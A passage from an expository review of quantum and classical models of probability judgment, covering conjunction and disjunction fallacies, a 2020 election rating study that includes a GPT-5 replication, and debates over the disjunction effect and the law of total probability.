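In six of the seven tasks, the last column is lower than the first, the opposite of what the model requires. The exception is the paid version of Linda, where the difference is between four students out of 147 and two out of 155. Asking about the more likely statement first never raised the share of "yes" answers to the other by more than five percentage points, and in four tasks it lowered that share. In the unpaid version of Linda, nearly all of the order effect was in the feminism question. It got "yes" answers from 33% of students when it came first and 56%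 when it followed the bank teller question.

Defenders of the model could reply that these students never judged a conjunction, so nobody knows how many of them would have committed the fallacy. They could also reply that a yes-or-no answer is different from a probability rating, because someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that Linda is a bank teller will probably say "no" every time. But the model uses the same squared length for both, and its supporters cite its success with survey questions as evidence for their general approach. If ratings and yes-or-no answers follow different rules, the survey results are little evidence about the Linda problem.

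The model also leaves unclear how rating a statement affects a person's beliefs. In the 2011 account, someone judging the conjunction settles the feminism question in their own mind but only estimates the probability of "bank teller". The model's creators told Boyer-Kassem and colleagues that the model did not specify the person's state of belief after this judgment. This makes it hard to derive predictions for the usual experiment, in which people rate one statement after another.

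The model also has difficulty with explicit answers. In the worked example, it predicts only a 33% chance that a person who says "yes" to "feminist" and then "yes" to "bank teller" will say "yes" when asked again whether Linda is a feminist. Most people would surely repeat their answer. Some theorists have proposed more general rules for how answers change beliefs, but Boyer-Kassem and colleagues note that these seem to have trouble with repeated answers too.

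### Weather, causes and effects

Costello and colleagues tested the model with ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. They started with the first Irish weather experiment, which Costello and Watts had used to support their noise model. Irish students have seen many days that were both cloudy and cold, and they use the same knowledge of seasons and weather to judge both events. By the 2011 paper's criteria, these questions should be compatible, so fallacies should be rare. Fallacy rates for the 12 pairs of events ranged from 37% to 66%.

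Random error could explain some fallacies with compatible questions, but it doesn't readily explain why they also appeared in the average ratings. The average rating was 0.24 for "sleety" but 0.37 for "cloudy and sleety", and 0.17 for "thundery" but 0.28 for "cold and thundery".

To check whether the questions were compatible, Costello and colleagues compared people who thought A was more likely than B with people who thought B was more likely than A. Under the rule that people consider the more likely event first, the two groups consider the events in opposite orders, so they should rate the conjunction differently if the questions are incompatible. Only "sunny and sleety" showed a significant difference, and it had the lowest fallacy rate.

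This is a weak check. For pairs such as "cloudy" and "sleety", few people can have thought the second event more likely, which leaves one group very small. The groups may also differ in their beliefs about the weather. Costello and colleagues call the test somewhat indirect and turned next to predictions they expected to hold for both compatible and incompatible questions.

These predictions concern sums that would be zero for coherent probabilities. Costello and colleagues assume that a person considers the two events in the same order in every compound statement. Under that assumption, the quantum model makes most of the sums zero and gives the others opposite signs. In the second weather experiment, all the averages were positive. The model looks much better, however, if the likelier event comes first in each statement separately. For "feminist and not a bank teller", this means starting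 with "not a bank teller". The table shows what both assumptions imply for the worked example, with A as "feminist" and B as "bank teller", along with the lowest average for any of the nine weather pairs:

| Sum | A considered first throughout | Likelier part first in each statement | Lowest weather average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | −0.36 | 0 | 0.13 |
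| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P(A and B) + P(B and not A) − P(B) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The worked example shows that the model doesn't have to produce opposite signs, though it isn't a prediction about Irish weather. The likelier-first rule is part of the 2011 model and also gives the disjunction its probability of 0.68. The positive averages therefore refute the model only if people keep to one order throughout.

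Even with the flexible order, if B is the less likely event, the second sum is exactly zero for anyone whose probabilities for the two events add up to less than 1. Most Irish students probably meet this condition for "sunny" and "icy", so one of the first two sums should have averaged close to zero for that pair, whichever event is less likely. The averages were 0.11 and 0.16. The noise model predicts positive values for all five sums, so it still explains these results better.

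The remaining two experiments used events with a causal order. Under the quantum model, if people consider the cause first, they can't judge the conjunction more probable than the cause, so they should only ever rate it above the effect. Costello and colleagues asked 19 students about events such as a rise in cigarette taxes and a later fall in smoking. The students rated the conjunction above the causing event (or its negation) in 34% of cases and above the effect (or its negation) in 30%.

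Costello and colleagues also had 85 Americans rank statements in six short scenarios, such as one in which Jerry has won $10 million in a lottery and may retire within five years. Participants ranked the conjunction above the cause 18% of the time and above the effect 13% of the time. Among those who thought the first event was a strong cause of the second, both rates were 17%. Rates this low could be partly due to carelessness, and Costello and colleagues allow that a quantum model with added noise might explain them. But they point out that the noise would have to offset the interference term, which applies only to the effect, closely enough to make the two rates equal.

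Seventeen of the 19 students rated "Dublin Bus does not increase ticket prices and passenger numbers increase" as more probable than "Dublin Bus does not increase ticket prices", by an average of 0.23, which carelessness can't explain. The decision on prices comes first and influences passenger numbers, so the cause-first rule forbids this fallacy. The likelier-first rule allows it, because the students thought a rise in passenger numbers much more probable than a freeze in prices.

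The bus result therefore counts against the rule that causes come first, but the model's geometry could still be right. Defenders could drop that rule and let the likelier event always come first, but they would lose one of the few predictions about order that researchers can check without first looking at people's ratings. Huang and colleagues later added random sampling to the quantum model, creating the quantum sequential sampler, and compared it with rival classical models on a much larger set of judgments.

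## The 2020 election study

Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked Americans how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states. Each participant made 78 judgments about three states, so a model had to explain a person's conjunction and disjunction fallacies along with their other answers.

Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues analyzed these data in two papers. *Quantum Sequential Sampler*, a 2023 conference paper, introduced a new model and compared it with the Bayesian sampler. The full 2024 paper revised the model and added further tests. It reports 1,451 participants, which is the number recruited. The researchers excluded 289 people who failed an attention check, looked like spam bots or left out answers, so both papers analyze 1,162 people.

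### The judgments

The participants took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $2.25 for about 25 minutes. About half answered questions about Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and the rest answered questions about Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The researchers used pilot studies to find questions likely to produce fallacies, so the error rates don't show how common such errors are in general.

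| Type of judgment | Example | Number per person |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | Biden wins Ohio | 6 |
| Conjunction | Biden wins Ohio and Trump wins Michigan | 24 |
| Disjunction | Biden wins Ohio or Trump wins Michigan | 24 |
| Conditional | Biden wins Ohio, given that Trump wins Michigan | 24 |

The conjunctions and disjunctions each consisted of 12 statements in two orders. Participants rated the single events first and gave every answer on a slider from 0 to 100 that started at 50. The researchers treated "Trump wins Ohio" as the negation of "Biden wins Ohio", ignoring the tiny chance that a third candidate would win.

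### Double fallacies and totals above 100%

Participants committed the conjunction fallacy in 59.4% of cases and the disjunction fallacy in 53%. Many of the errors were double fallacies, though the published figures conflict. According to the full paper, people rated 22.7% of conjunctions above only one part and 36.7% above both. Imannezhad and colleagues reanalyzed data from 553 of the same participants and found the opposite split, with 63% of the errors single fallacies and 37% double. One of the papers probably has the labels swapped. Either way, people rated more than a fifth of the conjunctions above both parts.

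The more surprising result was that binary complementarity failed. Earlier research had mostly found that people's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to about 100%. Here the total was above 100% in 72% of cases and averaged about 120%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wording may have contributed, since people judged "Trump wins" and "Biden wins" instead of an explicit negation. A Trump supporter who expects Biden to win Michigan may also be reluctant to give Trump a low number.

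Careless answers could also have contributed. Someone who moved the slider at random would commit each fallacy in about 67% of cases, and the sum of their ratings for the two candidates in a state would differ from 100 by 33 points on average. For the 553 participants in the reanalysis, the average difference was 25 points. The full paper calls its attention check "fairly soft", but it also reports that all but 29 participants used at least ten different points on the scale.

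People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, committed fewer fallacies of both kinds. Huang and colleagues think this may reflect a difference between intuitive and analytical reasoning. It could also mean that these people paid more attention to both the puzzles and the sliders.

### From a quantum probability to a rating

The quantum sequential sampler has two stages. The first uses the 2011 quantum model to produce an underlying probability, and the second turns that probability into a rating.

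Suppose a participant gives Biden a probability of 0.70 of winning Michigan and 0.40 of winning Ohio, but raises the Ohio figure to 0.65 once they have concluded that he wins Michigan. The quantum model considers the more likely event first, so the probability that Biden wins both states is 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455. This is higher than the 0.40 for Ohio alone, which is impossible in a classical probability table. The model's interference term allows it. If that term is set to zero and the classical limits are imposed, the model's first stage produces ordinary probabilities.

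The second stage is a random walk along the response scale. Imagine a marker that starts at a random position, with low and high positions equally likely, and then moves up or down one point at a time. A higher underlying probability makes upward steps more frequent. When the time is up, the marker's position is the person's rating. For an event with underlying probability P, the average numbers of steps in one unit of time are

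upward: αP + 1 + b

downward: α(1 − P) + 1.

Here α is the strength of the evidence and b is a general bias towards high ratings. (For a bias towards low ratings, the extra steps go in the other direction.) With α = 40 and b = 10, the average rating is 50 + 40(2P − 1) + 10, or 20 + 80P, as long as the marker rarely reaches the ends of the scale. The example then works out as follows:

| Event | Underlying probability | Steps up and down | Average rating |
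|---|---|---|---|
| Biden wins Michigan | 0.70 | 39 and 13 | 76 |
| Biden wins Ohio | 0.40 | 27 and 25 | 52 |
| Trump wins Ohio | 0.60 | 35 and 17 | 68 |
| Biden wins both states | 0.455 | 29.2 and 22.8 | 56.4 |

The ratings for the two candidates in Ohio add up to 120, although the underlying probabilities add up to 1. The excess is twice the bias b and is unrelated to quantum probability. The conjunction fallacy in this example does come from the quantum stage, because the second stage works the same way for every question and cannot reverse the order of two average ratings.

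For the same reason, the model cannot produce double fallacies in average ratings. The underlying probability of a conjunction never exceeds that of its likelier part, so only the randomness of the walk can push an individual rating above those of both parts. If the first stage is classical, this can happen at most a third of the time. Of the two conflicting figures, 36.7% would exceed the classical version's limit and 22.7% would not.

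Huang and colleagues also simplify the first stage by assuming that interference normally affects only the less likely event. They acknowledge that this biases the model towards conjunction fallacies. The assumption also makes disjunction fallacies hard to produce. Without interference, Michigan's 0.70 is the sum of two routes, "Ohio, then Michigan" and "not Ohio, then Michigan". The model calculates "Michigan or Ohio" by adding the second route to Ohio's 0.40. This total can't be less than 0.70, because Ohio's 0.40 includes the first route.

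The exception occurs when the interference term would push a probability outside its permitted range. The fitting procedure then resets the term to the limit, and the simplification no longer holds. The QQ equality, the best-supported prediction of the original quantum model, can also fail. Huang and colleagues report that many participants' answers required this exception.

### The comparison with the Bayesian sampler

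The 2023 paper fitted the quantum sequential sampler and the Bayesian sampler to each participant separately. The quantum sequential sampler had the better BIC for 769 people, or 66%. Its average BIC was 609.4, compared with 662.9 for the Bayesian sampler and 718.4 for random guessing.

The researchers then fitted the models without the 24 conjunctions and used them to predict those judgments. The quantum sequential sampler gave better predictions for 78% of participants. When the researchers withheld the disjunctions instead, its average score was slightly worse than the Bayesian sampler's (209.6 against 205.6, where lower is better), although it did better for 52% of participants. The interference term improved the fit significantly for only 403 participants (35%).

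The full paper adds a version of the model with no interference, which makes it possible to separate the two stages. These are its average scores, with the scores for random guessing in the last two rows taken from the 2023 paper:

| Test | Quantum version | Classical version | Bayesian sampler | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC for all 78 judgments | 616.5 | 618.3 | 662.9 | 718.4 |
| Predicting unseen conjunctions | 183.8 | 185.8 | 231.2 | 221.1 |
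| Predicting unseen disjunctions | 209.6 | 217.0 | 204.7 | 221.1 |

Nearly all of the quantum version's advantage over the Bayesian sampler comes from the response stage. The quantum version beats the sampler by 46.4 BIC points, and the classical version beats it by 44.6, or 96% as much. The classical version and the sampler both have nine parameters, so the complexity penalty doesn't affect the 44.6-point difference. The classical version also keeps 96% of the advantage on unseen conjunctions.

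The Bayesian sampler predicted conjunctions worse than random guessing did, largely because of the bias towards high ratings. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities must average 0.25. The sampler can raise that average towards 0.50 but not past it. Yet in the 2023 paper, every average rating for Ohio and Michigan was above 50, including those for the conjunctions. Unlike the random walk, the sampler has no parameter for this bias.

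None of the models predicts individual answers precisely. The BIC scores imply that the quantum version assigns an average probability (geometric mean) of about 2.5% to the exact number a person chose, compared with 2.4% for the classical version, 1.8% for the Bayesian sampler and 1% for guessing.

### What the interference term adds

In the full paper, interference improved the fit significantly for 576 participants, or 50%. This is up from 35% with the same participants, so the count depends on how the researchers specify the model. Chance would produce only about 58 significant results at the usual 5% level. At a stricter threshold (p < 0.00008), the number falls to 95, but chance would produce almost none. The quantum version also predicted unseen conjunctions better than the classical version for 58% of participants, and unseen disjunctions for 60%.

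These results show that coherent beliefs with one shared response process don't describe everyone, but not that a quantum process is what's missing. Any tendency to treat compound statements differently, such as averaging their parts or misreading them more often, could make an interference term improve the fit. A stronger test would be to give the classical version an extra parameter for compound statements, like the one Costello and Watts added to their noise model, and check whether interference still improves the fit.

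Other results give interference little support. Under the paper's approximation, the average addition-law sum should be proportional to the interference term, but the observed sum was close to zero. This could happen if interference had opposite signs in different people, or if people gave similar ratings to everything, since 60 + 60 − 60 − 60 is zero.

The original quantum model also predicts that people who are prone to one fallacy should be prone to the other. Imannezhad and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 in their reanalysis of 553 participants, but they point out that the added noise makes the newer model's prediction less clear. Simple noise accounts also have trouble explaining the result, because noisier people should commit more of both fallacies. An opposing tendency may have cancelled this out, since people who give high ratings to all compound statements commit more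 conjunction fallacies but fewer disjunction fallacies.

Participants rated "A and B" and "B and A" about the same, with almost no evidence of order effects. Huang and colleagues think people read the whole statement and then consider the likelier event first, regardless of the written order. This explanation is compatible with the quantum model, but ordinary probability predicts the same result without the extra rule about order.

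### The altered rival

To make the comparison, the researchers had to change the Bayesian sampler. In the original, someone who draws eight samples can give only nine different answers. A rating anywhere else on the slider would have a probability of zero, so a single such rating would refute the model. Zhu and colleagues had avoided this problem by fitting average answers or assuming that people round their estimates.

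Huang and colleagues assumed instead that people report a random value from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each probability is given the samples. This makes the answers more variable. In the earlier example of an event that never occurs in eight samples, the original model always gives 0.10. The altered model's answers still average 0.10 but have a standard deviation of 0.09. For an event with a probability of one half, the change raises the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.20, with the same prior and sample size.

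Calculating a BIC score from slider ratings required some change of this kind. But one of the sampler's distinctive predictions is how the average of people's answers relates to their spread, and the change replaces that relationship with a different one. The poor fit therefore counts most directly against the altered version. Both versions assume complementarity, however, so the 120% totals are a problem for the original too.

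The result also depends on the data. When Huang and colleagues fitted the models to the weather judgments that Zhu and colleagues had collected, the models fit almost equally well. The published BIC scores for five pairs of events add up to 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler, 1,613 for the classical version of the new model and 1,614 for the quantum version. The sampler did better on three pairs and the new model on two.

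Huang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Participants in the weather study typed their answers, which encourages rounding, and answered each question three times. They also gave fewer distinct judgments. People may find weather events easier to consider together than election results. The upward bias is another likely reason, since the earlier weather studies had not found violations of complementarity.

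Advocates of sampling models do not appear to have published a direct reply. The autocorrelated sampler that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023 predates the full paper. Huang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because nobody could yet fit it directly to data, and because its average judgments would be much like the original sampler's. A more promising classical response would be the asymmetric prior that Tee and colleagues used for dice rolls. A prior that favors high probabilities would raise the ratings for both candidates and push their total above 100%. Huang and colleagues describe the quantum sequential sampler as the only model they know of that explains such totals, but an asymmetric prior could do so without quantum probability.

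A follow-up by the same group, *Cognitive reflection and Normality Identities*, added the noise model to the comparison, along with 16 sums that would equal 1 if the probabilities were coherent. The quantum sequential sampler best captured how fallacies became less frequent as reflection test scores rose, though the follow-up also reports limitations of the model.

### The same task with GPT-5

Imannezhad and colleagues gave the election questions to GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They ran it 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the original participants. GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of cases and the disjunction fallacy in 18.7%, and 99.5% of these were single fallacies. Its ratings for the two candidates in a state almost always added up to exactly 100. GPT-5's knowledge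 of who won in 2020 doesn't seem to explain the low error rates, because they were even lower when the researchers asked about unnamed candidates in 2028.

GPT-5's rates for the two fallacies correlated at 0.97 across the profiles. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both, and that the pattern resembles the 2011 quantum model, which allows single fallacies but not double ones. But complementarity alone could produce the correlation. If GPT-5 rates "Biden wins Ohio" at 25 and "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan" at 30, complementarity requires ratings of 75 for "Trump wins Ohio" and 70 for "Trump wins Ohio or Michigan", which is a disjunction fallacy of the same size. GPT-5's ratings for the four combinations of winners in two states also added up to almost exactly 100. Under the 2011 model, they need not add up to 100 when the likelier event comes first in each statement.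 In the earlier Linda example, the four combinations would add up to 136%.

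## The disjunction effect and the law of total probability

Evidence for quantum models also comes from people's choices, especially the disjunction effect. In this effect, people choose an option less often when they don't know whether something is true than when they know it is true or know it is false. Many researchers treat this as a violation of the law of total probability, and quantum theorists explain the violation by interference.

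### Gambles and prisoners

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported the effect in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). They asked 98 people to imagine that they had just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now take it again. People were first asked to imagine that they had won. A week later, they were asked to imagine that they had lost, and ten days after that, that they would learn the result only after deciding. According to *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020), 69% accepted the second gamble after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% did when they didn't know the result. When separate groups answered the three versions, the figures were 69%, 57% and 38%.

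This pattern seems to conflict with the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. Under this principle, someone who prefers an option if an event happens, and also if it doesn't, should prefer that option when they don't know whether the event happens.

Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* reports a similar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants played a series of games, each against a different student, in which both players could cooperate or defect. Defecting paid a player more whatever the opponent did, but both players earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) reports that participants defected in 97% of games when they knew the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and only 63% when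 they didn't know.

Tversky and Shafir propose that people look for a reason to act. Someone who has just won $200 may feel able to risk $100, while someone who has just lost $100 may want to win it back. Both have a reason to gamble again, but someone who doesn't know the result may have no clear reason and so decline. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* says that people are often "reluctant to think through the implications of each outcome", and supports this with the finding that they obey the sure-thing principle once they become aware of what they would prefer in each case. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shafir and Tversky also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their own cooperation could make the opponent cooperate.

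### Replications of the gamble

Later experiments have seldom reproduced the effect with gambles. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner found no significant effect in 2001, whether they used the original stakes (in Austrian schillings), lower stakes or real money. In 2007, Lambdin and Burdsal argued that only participants who would gamble again after both a win and a loss are relevant, and that Kühberger's results might still show an effect among them.

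The table compares experiments in which each person answered all three versions. Except for the original results, the percentages come from adding up the response patterns that Broekaert and colleagues list, and rounding may put them off by a point.

| Experiment | People | Accepted after a win | Accepted after a loss | Accepted without knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% |
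| Kühberger and colleagues, lower stakes | 35 | 80% | 38% | 43% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 64% | 47% | 39% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% |

Only Lambdin and Burdsal's participants showed the original pattern, and the difference between 47% and 39% is about four people. In the last row, people accepted most often when they didn't know the result, which is the reverse of the original effect.

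Broekaert and colleagues found that this reversal depended on attitudes to risk. They also offered each participant ten single gambles, with no earlier result to consider, and classed the 429 people who refused at least one as more risk averse. These people showed the disjunction effect if they first saw the gambles where the earlier result was known, and the reverse if they first saw those where it was unknown. People who accepted all ten single gambles showed neither pattern.

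When the same people answered all three versions, Tversky and Shafir always put the version with the unknown result last, so the order may have contributed to their effect. But the order can't explain why they found almost the same rates with separate groups that each answered only one version.

FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 study by Ziano and colleagues that reproduced a related finding about paying to learn an outcome before deciding, but not the finding about gambles.

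### Telling people a fact and conditioning on it

The Prisoner's Dilemma results appear to break the law of total probability. Under that law, the overall defection rate must be a weighted average of the rates when the opponent is known to defect and known to cooperate. Those rates were 97% and 84%, and no weighted average of them can be as low as the observed 63%, however likely the opponent is to defect. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) makes the same argument about majorities, that if a choice has a probability above one half in both cases, its overall probability must be too.

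This argument assumes that telling people a fact is the same as conditioning on it. But conditioning on an event only selects the cases in which it happened, without changing them. Suppose a commuter takes the bus after hearing a frost warning on the radio, and otherwise takes the train. If the radio is broken all winter, the commuter takes the train every day, including frosty days, so the probability of taking the bus given frost is zero. Repairing the radio would change what the commuter does, and no law of probability determines by how much.

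Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, apply this distinction to the experiments. Participants who don't know the opponent's move can't react to it, so they should defect equally often whether the opponent has defected or cooperated. If half of the opponents defect, the two kinds of game follow separate calculations:

- opponent's move hidden: 0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 63% = 63%
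- opponent's move revealed: 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 84% = 90.5%.

The law of total probability holds in both calculations. The apparent violation comes from taking the 63% from one and the 97% and 84% from the other.

Dzhafarov and Kon had already made a more general version of this argument in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*. They regard probability theory as abstract mathematics, which makes no predictions about behavior and so cannot conflict with any experiment. They treat answers given under different conditions as different random variables, just like answers to different questions.

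Some of the disagreement is about what "a violation of the law of total probability (LTP)" means. Dzhafarov and Kon report that Busemeyer told them he and his colleagues mean that an event's probability can depend on which other events researchers record with it. Broekaert and colleagues mean a violation of "a prediction derived from the LTP". That prediction depends on the psychological assumption that people who don't know a fact behave like a mixture of people who know it is true and people who know it is false. The 63% is good evidence against this assumption.

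### Who breaks the sure-thing principle

*Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* argues that people who break the sure-thing principle must also be breaking the rules of classical probability. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens reject this with two imaginary populations:

| Population | Accept after a win | Accept after a loss | Accept without knowing | Who breaks the sure-thing principle |
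|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half accept only after a win, and half only after a loss | 50% | 50% | 0% | Nobody |
| Half accept after a win or a loss but not without knowing, and half accept only without knowing | 50% | 50% | 50% | Everybody |

Nobody in the top row is inconsistent, even though the row looks like an extreme disjunction effect. Someone who would gamble only after a win can reasonably refuse when they might have lost. Everyone in the bottom row breaks the principle, but the overall rates look ordinary.

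Overall rates can still reveal a violation of the sure-thing principle if they are extreme enough. Suppose 90% of people would accept after a win and 80% after a loss. At most 10% + 20% = 30% would refuse in at least one case, so at least 70% would accept in both. If everyone obeys the principle, at least 70% must also accept without knowing the outcome. In general, the rate without knowing must be at least the sum of the other two rates minus 100% and, by the same reasoning about refusals, at most their sum. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call this the disjunction law, and prove that the three overall rates alone allow no stricter test.

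For Tversky and Shafir's gamble, the lower limit is 69% + 59% − 100% = 28%, so the observed 36% doesn't show a violation. The individual answers do seem to show violations, since 26 people accepted the gamble after both a win and a loss but not when they didn't know the outcome, and another four did the opposite. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens therefore count 30 of the 98 participants as violating the principle.

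Broekaert and colleagues object to this kind of count because each answer may be partly random. The numbers support their objection. If every answer had been an independent random draw at the overall rates, the expected number of people with either pattern would be

98 × (0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 + 0.31 × 0.41 × 0.36) = 30.

This is exactly the number observed, so the 30 cases are no evidence that anyone had stable preferences that violated the principle. The drop to 36% still needs an explanation.

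The Prisoner's Dilemma provides stronger evidence against the sure-thing principle, which is a rule about rational choice. Participants defected in 97% of games when they knew the opponent had defected and in 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated. They would therefore have defected whichever move they learned of in at least 97% + 84% − 100% = 81% of games, but they defected in only 63% when they didn't know the move. In at least 18% of games, they must have cooperated without knowing the move even though they would have defected if they had known it. This assumes that the games were otherwise comparable, but 18 percentage points is a large gap. The results are thus hard to reconcile with the sure-thing principle, but they are compatible with the law of total probability.

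### Adding people who are unsure

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens treat "the opponent defects" as an event in the world. Nasu and Maruyama point out that many researchers mean a mental event, the participant's expectation that the opponent will defect. On that reading, the law of total probability averages over participants with different expectations, and the objection about hidden and revealed moves is inconclusive.

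On this reading, the usual argument also assumes that people who only expect the opponent to defect will defect at the same rate as people who know that the opponent defected. This treats every participant as certain of one move or the other, even though nobody has told them the opponent's move. Nasu and Maruyama drop this assumption. In their model, each participant has an expectation between 0 and 1 that the opponent will defect, and participants with similar expectations form a group. The groups with expectations of 0 and 1 behave like people who know the opponent's move, while the groups in between can defect at any rate.

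Suppose a fifth of participants are certain that the opponent will defect, a fifth are certain that the opponent will cooperate, and the remaining three fifths are unsure. If the unsure group defects about 45% of the time, the overall rate is

0.2 × 97% + 0.2 × 84% + 0.6 × 45% = 63%.

This is an ordinary application of the law of total probability with three groups instead of two. But the size of the unsure group was arbitrary, and other sizes work equally well:

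| Certain that the opponent will defect | Certain that the opponent will cooperate | Unsure | Defection rate needed in the unsure group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 22% |

Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model with three groups can match any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1. They make the two groups that are certain of the other player's move so small that these groups hardly affect the overall rate, then solve for the rate in the unsure group. For example, suppose people defected 10% of the time against known defectors, 20% against known cooperators and 95% without knowing the other player's move. The model would fit these rates if 2% of participants were certain the other player would defect, 2% were certain the other player would cooperate, and the remaining 96% defected about 98% of the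 time.

The theorem shows that the three rates cannot refute classical probability, but a model that would have fitted any result doesn't explain this one. The model leaves unexplained why people who are unsure of the other player's move would defect only 45% of the time, when those who know it nearly always defect, whichever move it is. Defecting pays more in both cases, so it should also appeal to someone who thinks each move equally likely. Tversky and Shafir's idea that uncertainty removes a clear reason to act could account for this, but it comes from psychology, not from the model.

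The model becomes testable if researchers measure its free parameters. Nasu and Maruyama note that experiments on the disjunction effect have not measured defection rates among people with intermediate expectations, and they propose studying how expectations vary. Researchers could also tell participants that the opponent had defected with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. If being unsure reduces defection, defection should be least common at an intermediate probability. Asking participants to guess the opponent's move is riskier, because guessing may change their choice. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens say that their argument doesn't apply to experiments that compare guessing with not guessing.

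### Interference, Markov models and hidden variables

In the quantum account, the beliefs "the opponent will defect" and "the opponent will cooperate" interfere when participants don't know the opponent's move. Learning the move removes the interference. If participants consider the two moves equally likely, the interference term would have to lower the probability that they defect from 0.905 to 0.63.

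Nasu and Maruyama prove that their classical model can match any three rates that a standard quantum model of this kind produces, as long as all three are strictly between 0 and 1. The reverse isn't true, because the quantum model can't produce the Prisoner's Dilemma results. Interference that makes defection less probable must make cooperation more probable by the same amount, since the two probabilities add up to 1. But people who knew the opponent's move cooperated in only 3% or 16% of games, depending on that move, and with rates this low, interference can't raise cooperation enough to match the results.

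With equal weights, the two routes to cooperation have probabilities of 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. Their square roots, 0.122 and 0.283, are the lengths that the quantum model adds. Even if both point in exactly the same direction, the probability of cooperation is only

(0.122 + 0.283)² = 0.164,

so the probability of defection is at least 0.836. Unequal weights can lower it to 0.81 but no further. This is the same 81% limit that the disjunction law sets, and the two limits coincide for any pair of known rates. The standard quantum model therefore can't produce overall rates that prove a violation of the sure-thing principle, which is what the Prisoner's Dilemma results do.

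A quantum model could fit results beyond this limit if learning the opponent's move also changed something else, such as how much people care about the payoffs, but its supporters would need evidence for that change. The original gamble results are within the limit, so interference can fit them.

Broekaert and colleagues developed a quantum model of their own gambling data and compared it with a classical Markov model of similar form. In a Markov model, a person is always in some definite state, such as "expects a win and intends to gamble", and moves between states with certain probabilities. If those probabilities don't depend on what people know, a group that doesn't know the outcome behaves like a mixture of winners and losers, so its gambling rate always lies between the winners' and losers' rates. Broekaert's Markov model also allowed earlier gambles to influence later ones, but it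 still couldn't reproduce the data. The quantum model reproduced all the main features of the data, including the reversal when unknown outcomes came first.

This is better evidence for the quantum approach than the Prisoner's Dilemma rates are, because the two models had matching structures and had to fit choices across five stake sizes and two orders. But it counts only against the Markov model tested, since Tull and Ozawa's theorem allows other classical models.

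Nasu and Maruyama describe two earlier attempts to explain the Prisoner's Dilemma results classically. In 2022, Xin and colleagues built a Markov model in which a person's uncertainty affects how their beliefs and intentions change. They measured uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which is highest when both moves seem equally likely. Like the model with an unsure group, their model lets uncertainty itself influence behavior, but it also describes how a decision develops over time.

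In 2018, Moreira and Wichert used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that influence one another, and added unobserved variables to it. Their networks could reproduce the observed rates, but only with increasingly complicated arrangements of these variables, and no single simple network covered both the known and unknown conditions. They adopted a quantum-like network instead.

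## What each account assumes and what it rules out

Every account in this dispute can produce a conjunction fallacy, so doing so is little evidence for any one of them. The accounts differ more in what they assume and in which results would refute them. The table includes averaging, which is not based on any theory of probability but often fits people's ratings.

| Account | Added assumption | Independent evidence for it | Covers both fallacies? | Allows double fallacies? | A result that would refute it |
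|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | People answer a different question from the one intended | Yes, for some people | Yes, but each fallacy needs its own misreading | Yes | People who confirm the intended reading make just as many errors |
| Confirmation | People report how strongly the evidence supports a statement | Yes: people judge support accurately | Yes, except with unrelated events | Yes | Strongly and weakly supported details cause equally many errors when they are equally probable and relevant |
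| Unreliable sources | People treat each statement as a claim by someone they may not trust | Little | Only with a further assumption about "or" | Yes | Changing people's trust in the source doesn't affect the errors |
| Averaging | People average the two ratings, with different weights for "and" and "or" | Some, from problems that state the probabilities | Yes | Only by chance | Errors change when only the link between the events changes (already found) |
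| Noise, equal for all events | People misread some remembered cases | Some: addition-law sums are often near zero | Yes | Only by chance | "A and B" has a higher average rating than A (already found) |
| Noise, greater for compound events | People misread "A and B" more often than A | Weak | Yes | In averages, only for improbable conjunctions | "A and B" averages above 0.5 while A averages below it |
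| Bayesian sampler | People draw fewer samples for "A and B" than for A | None so far | Yes | In averages, only for improbable conjunctions | The spread of answers implies equally large samples for both |
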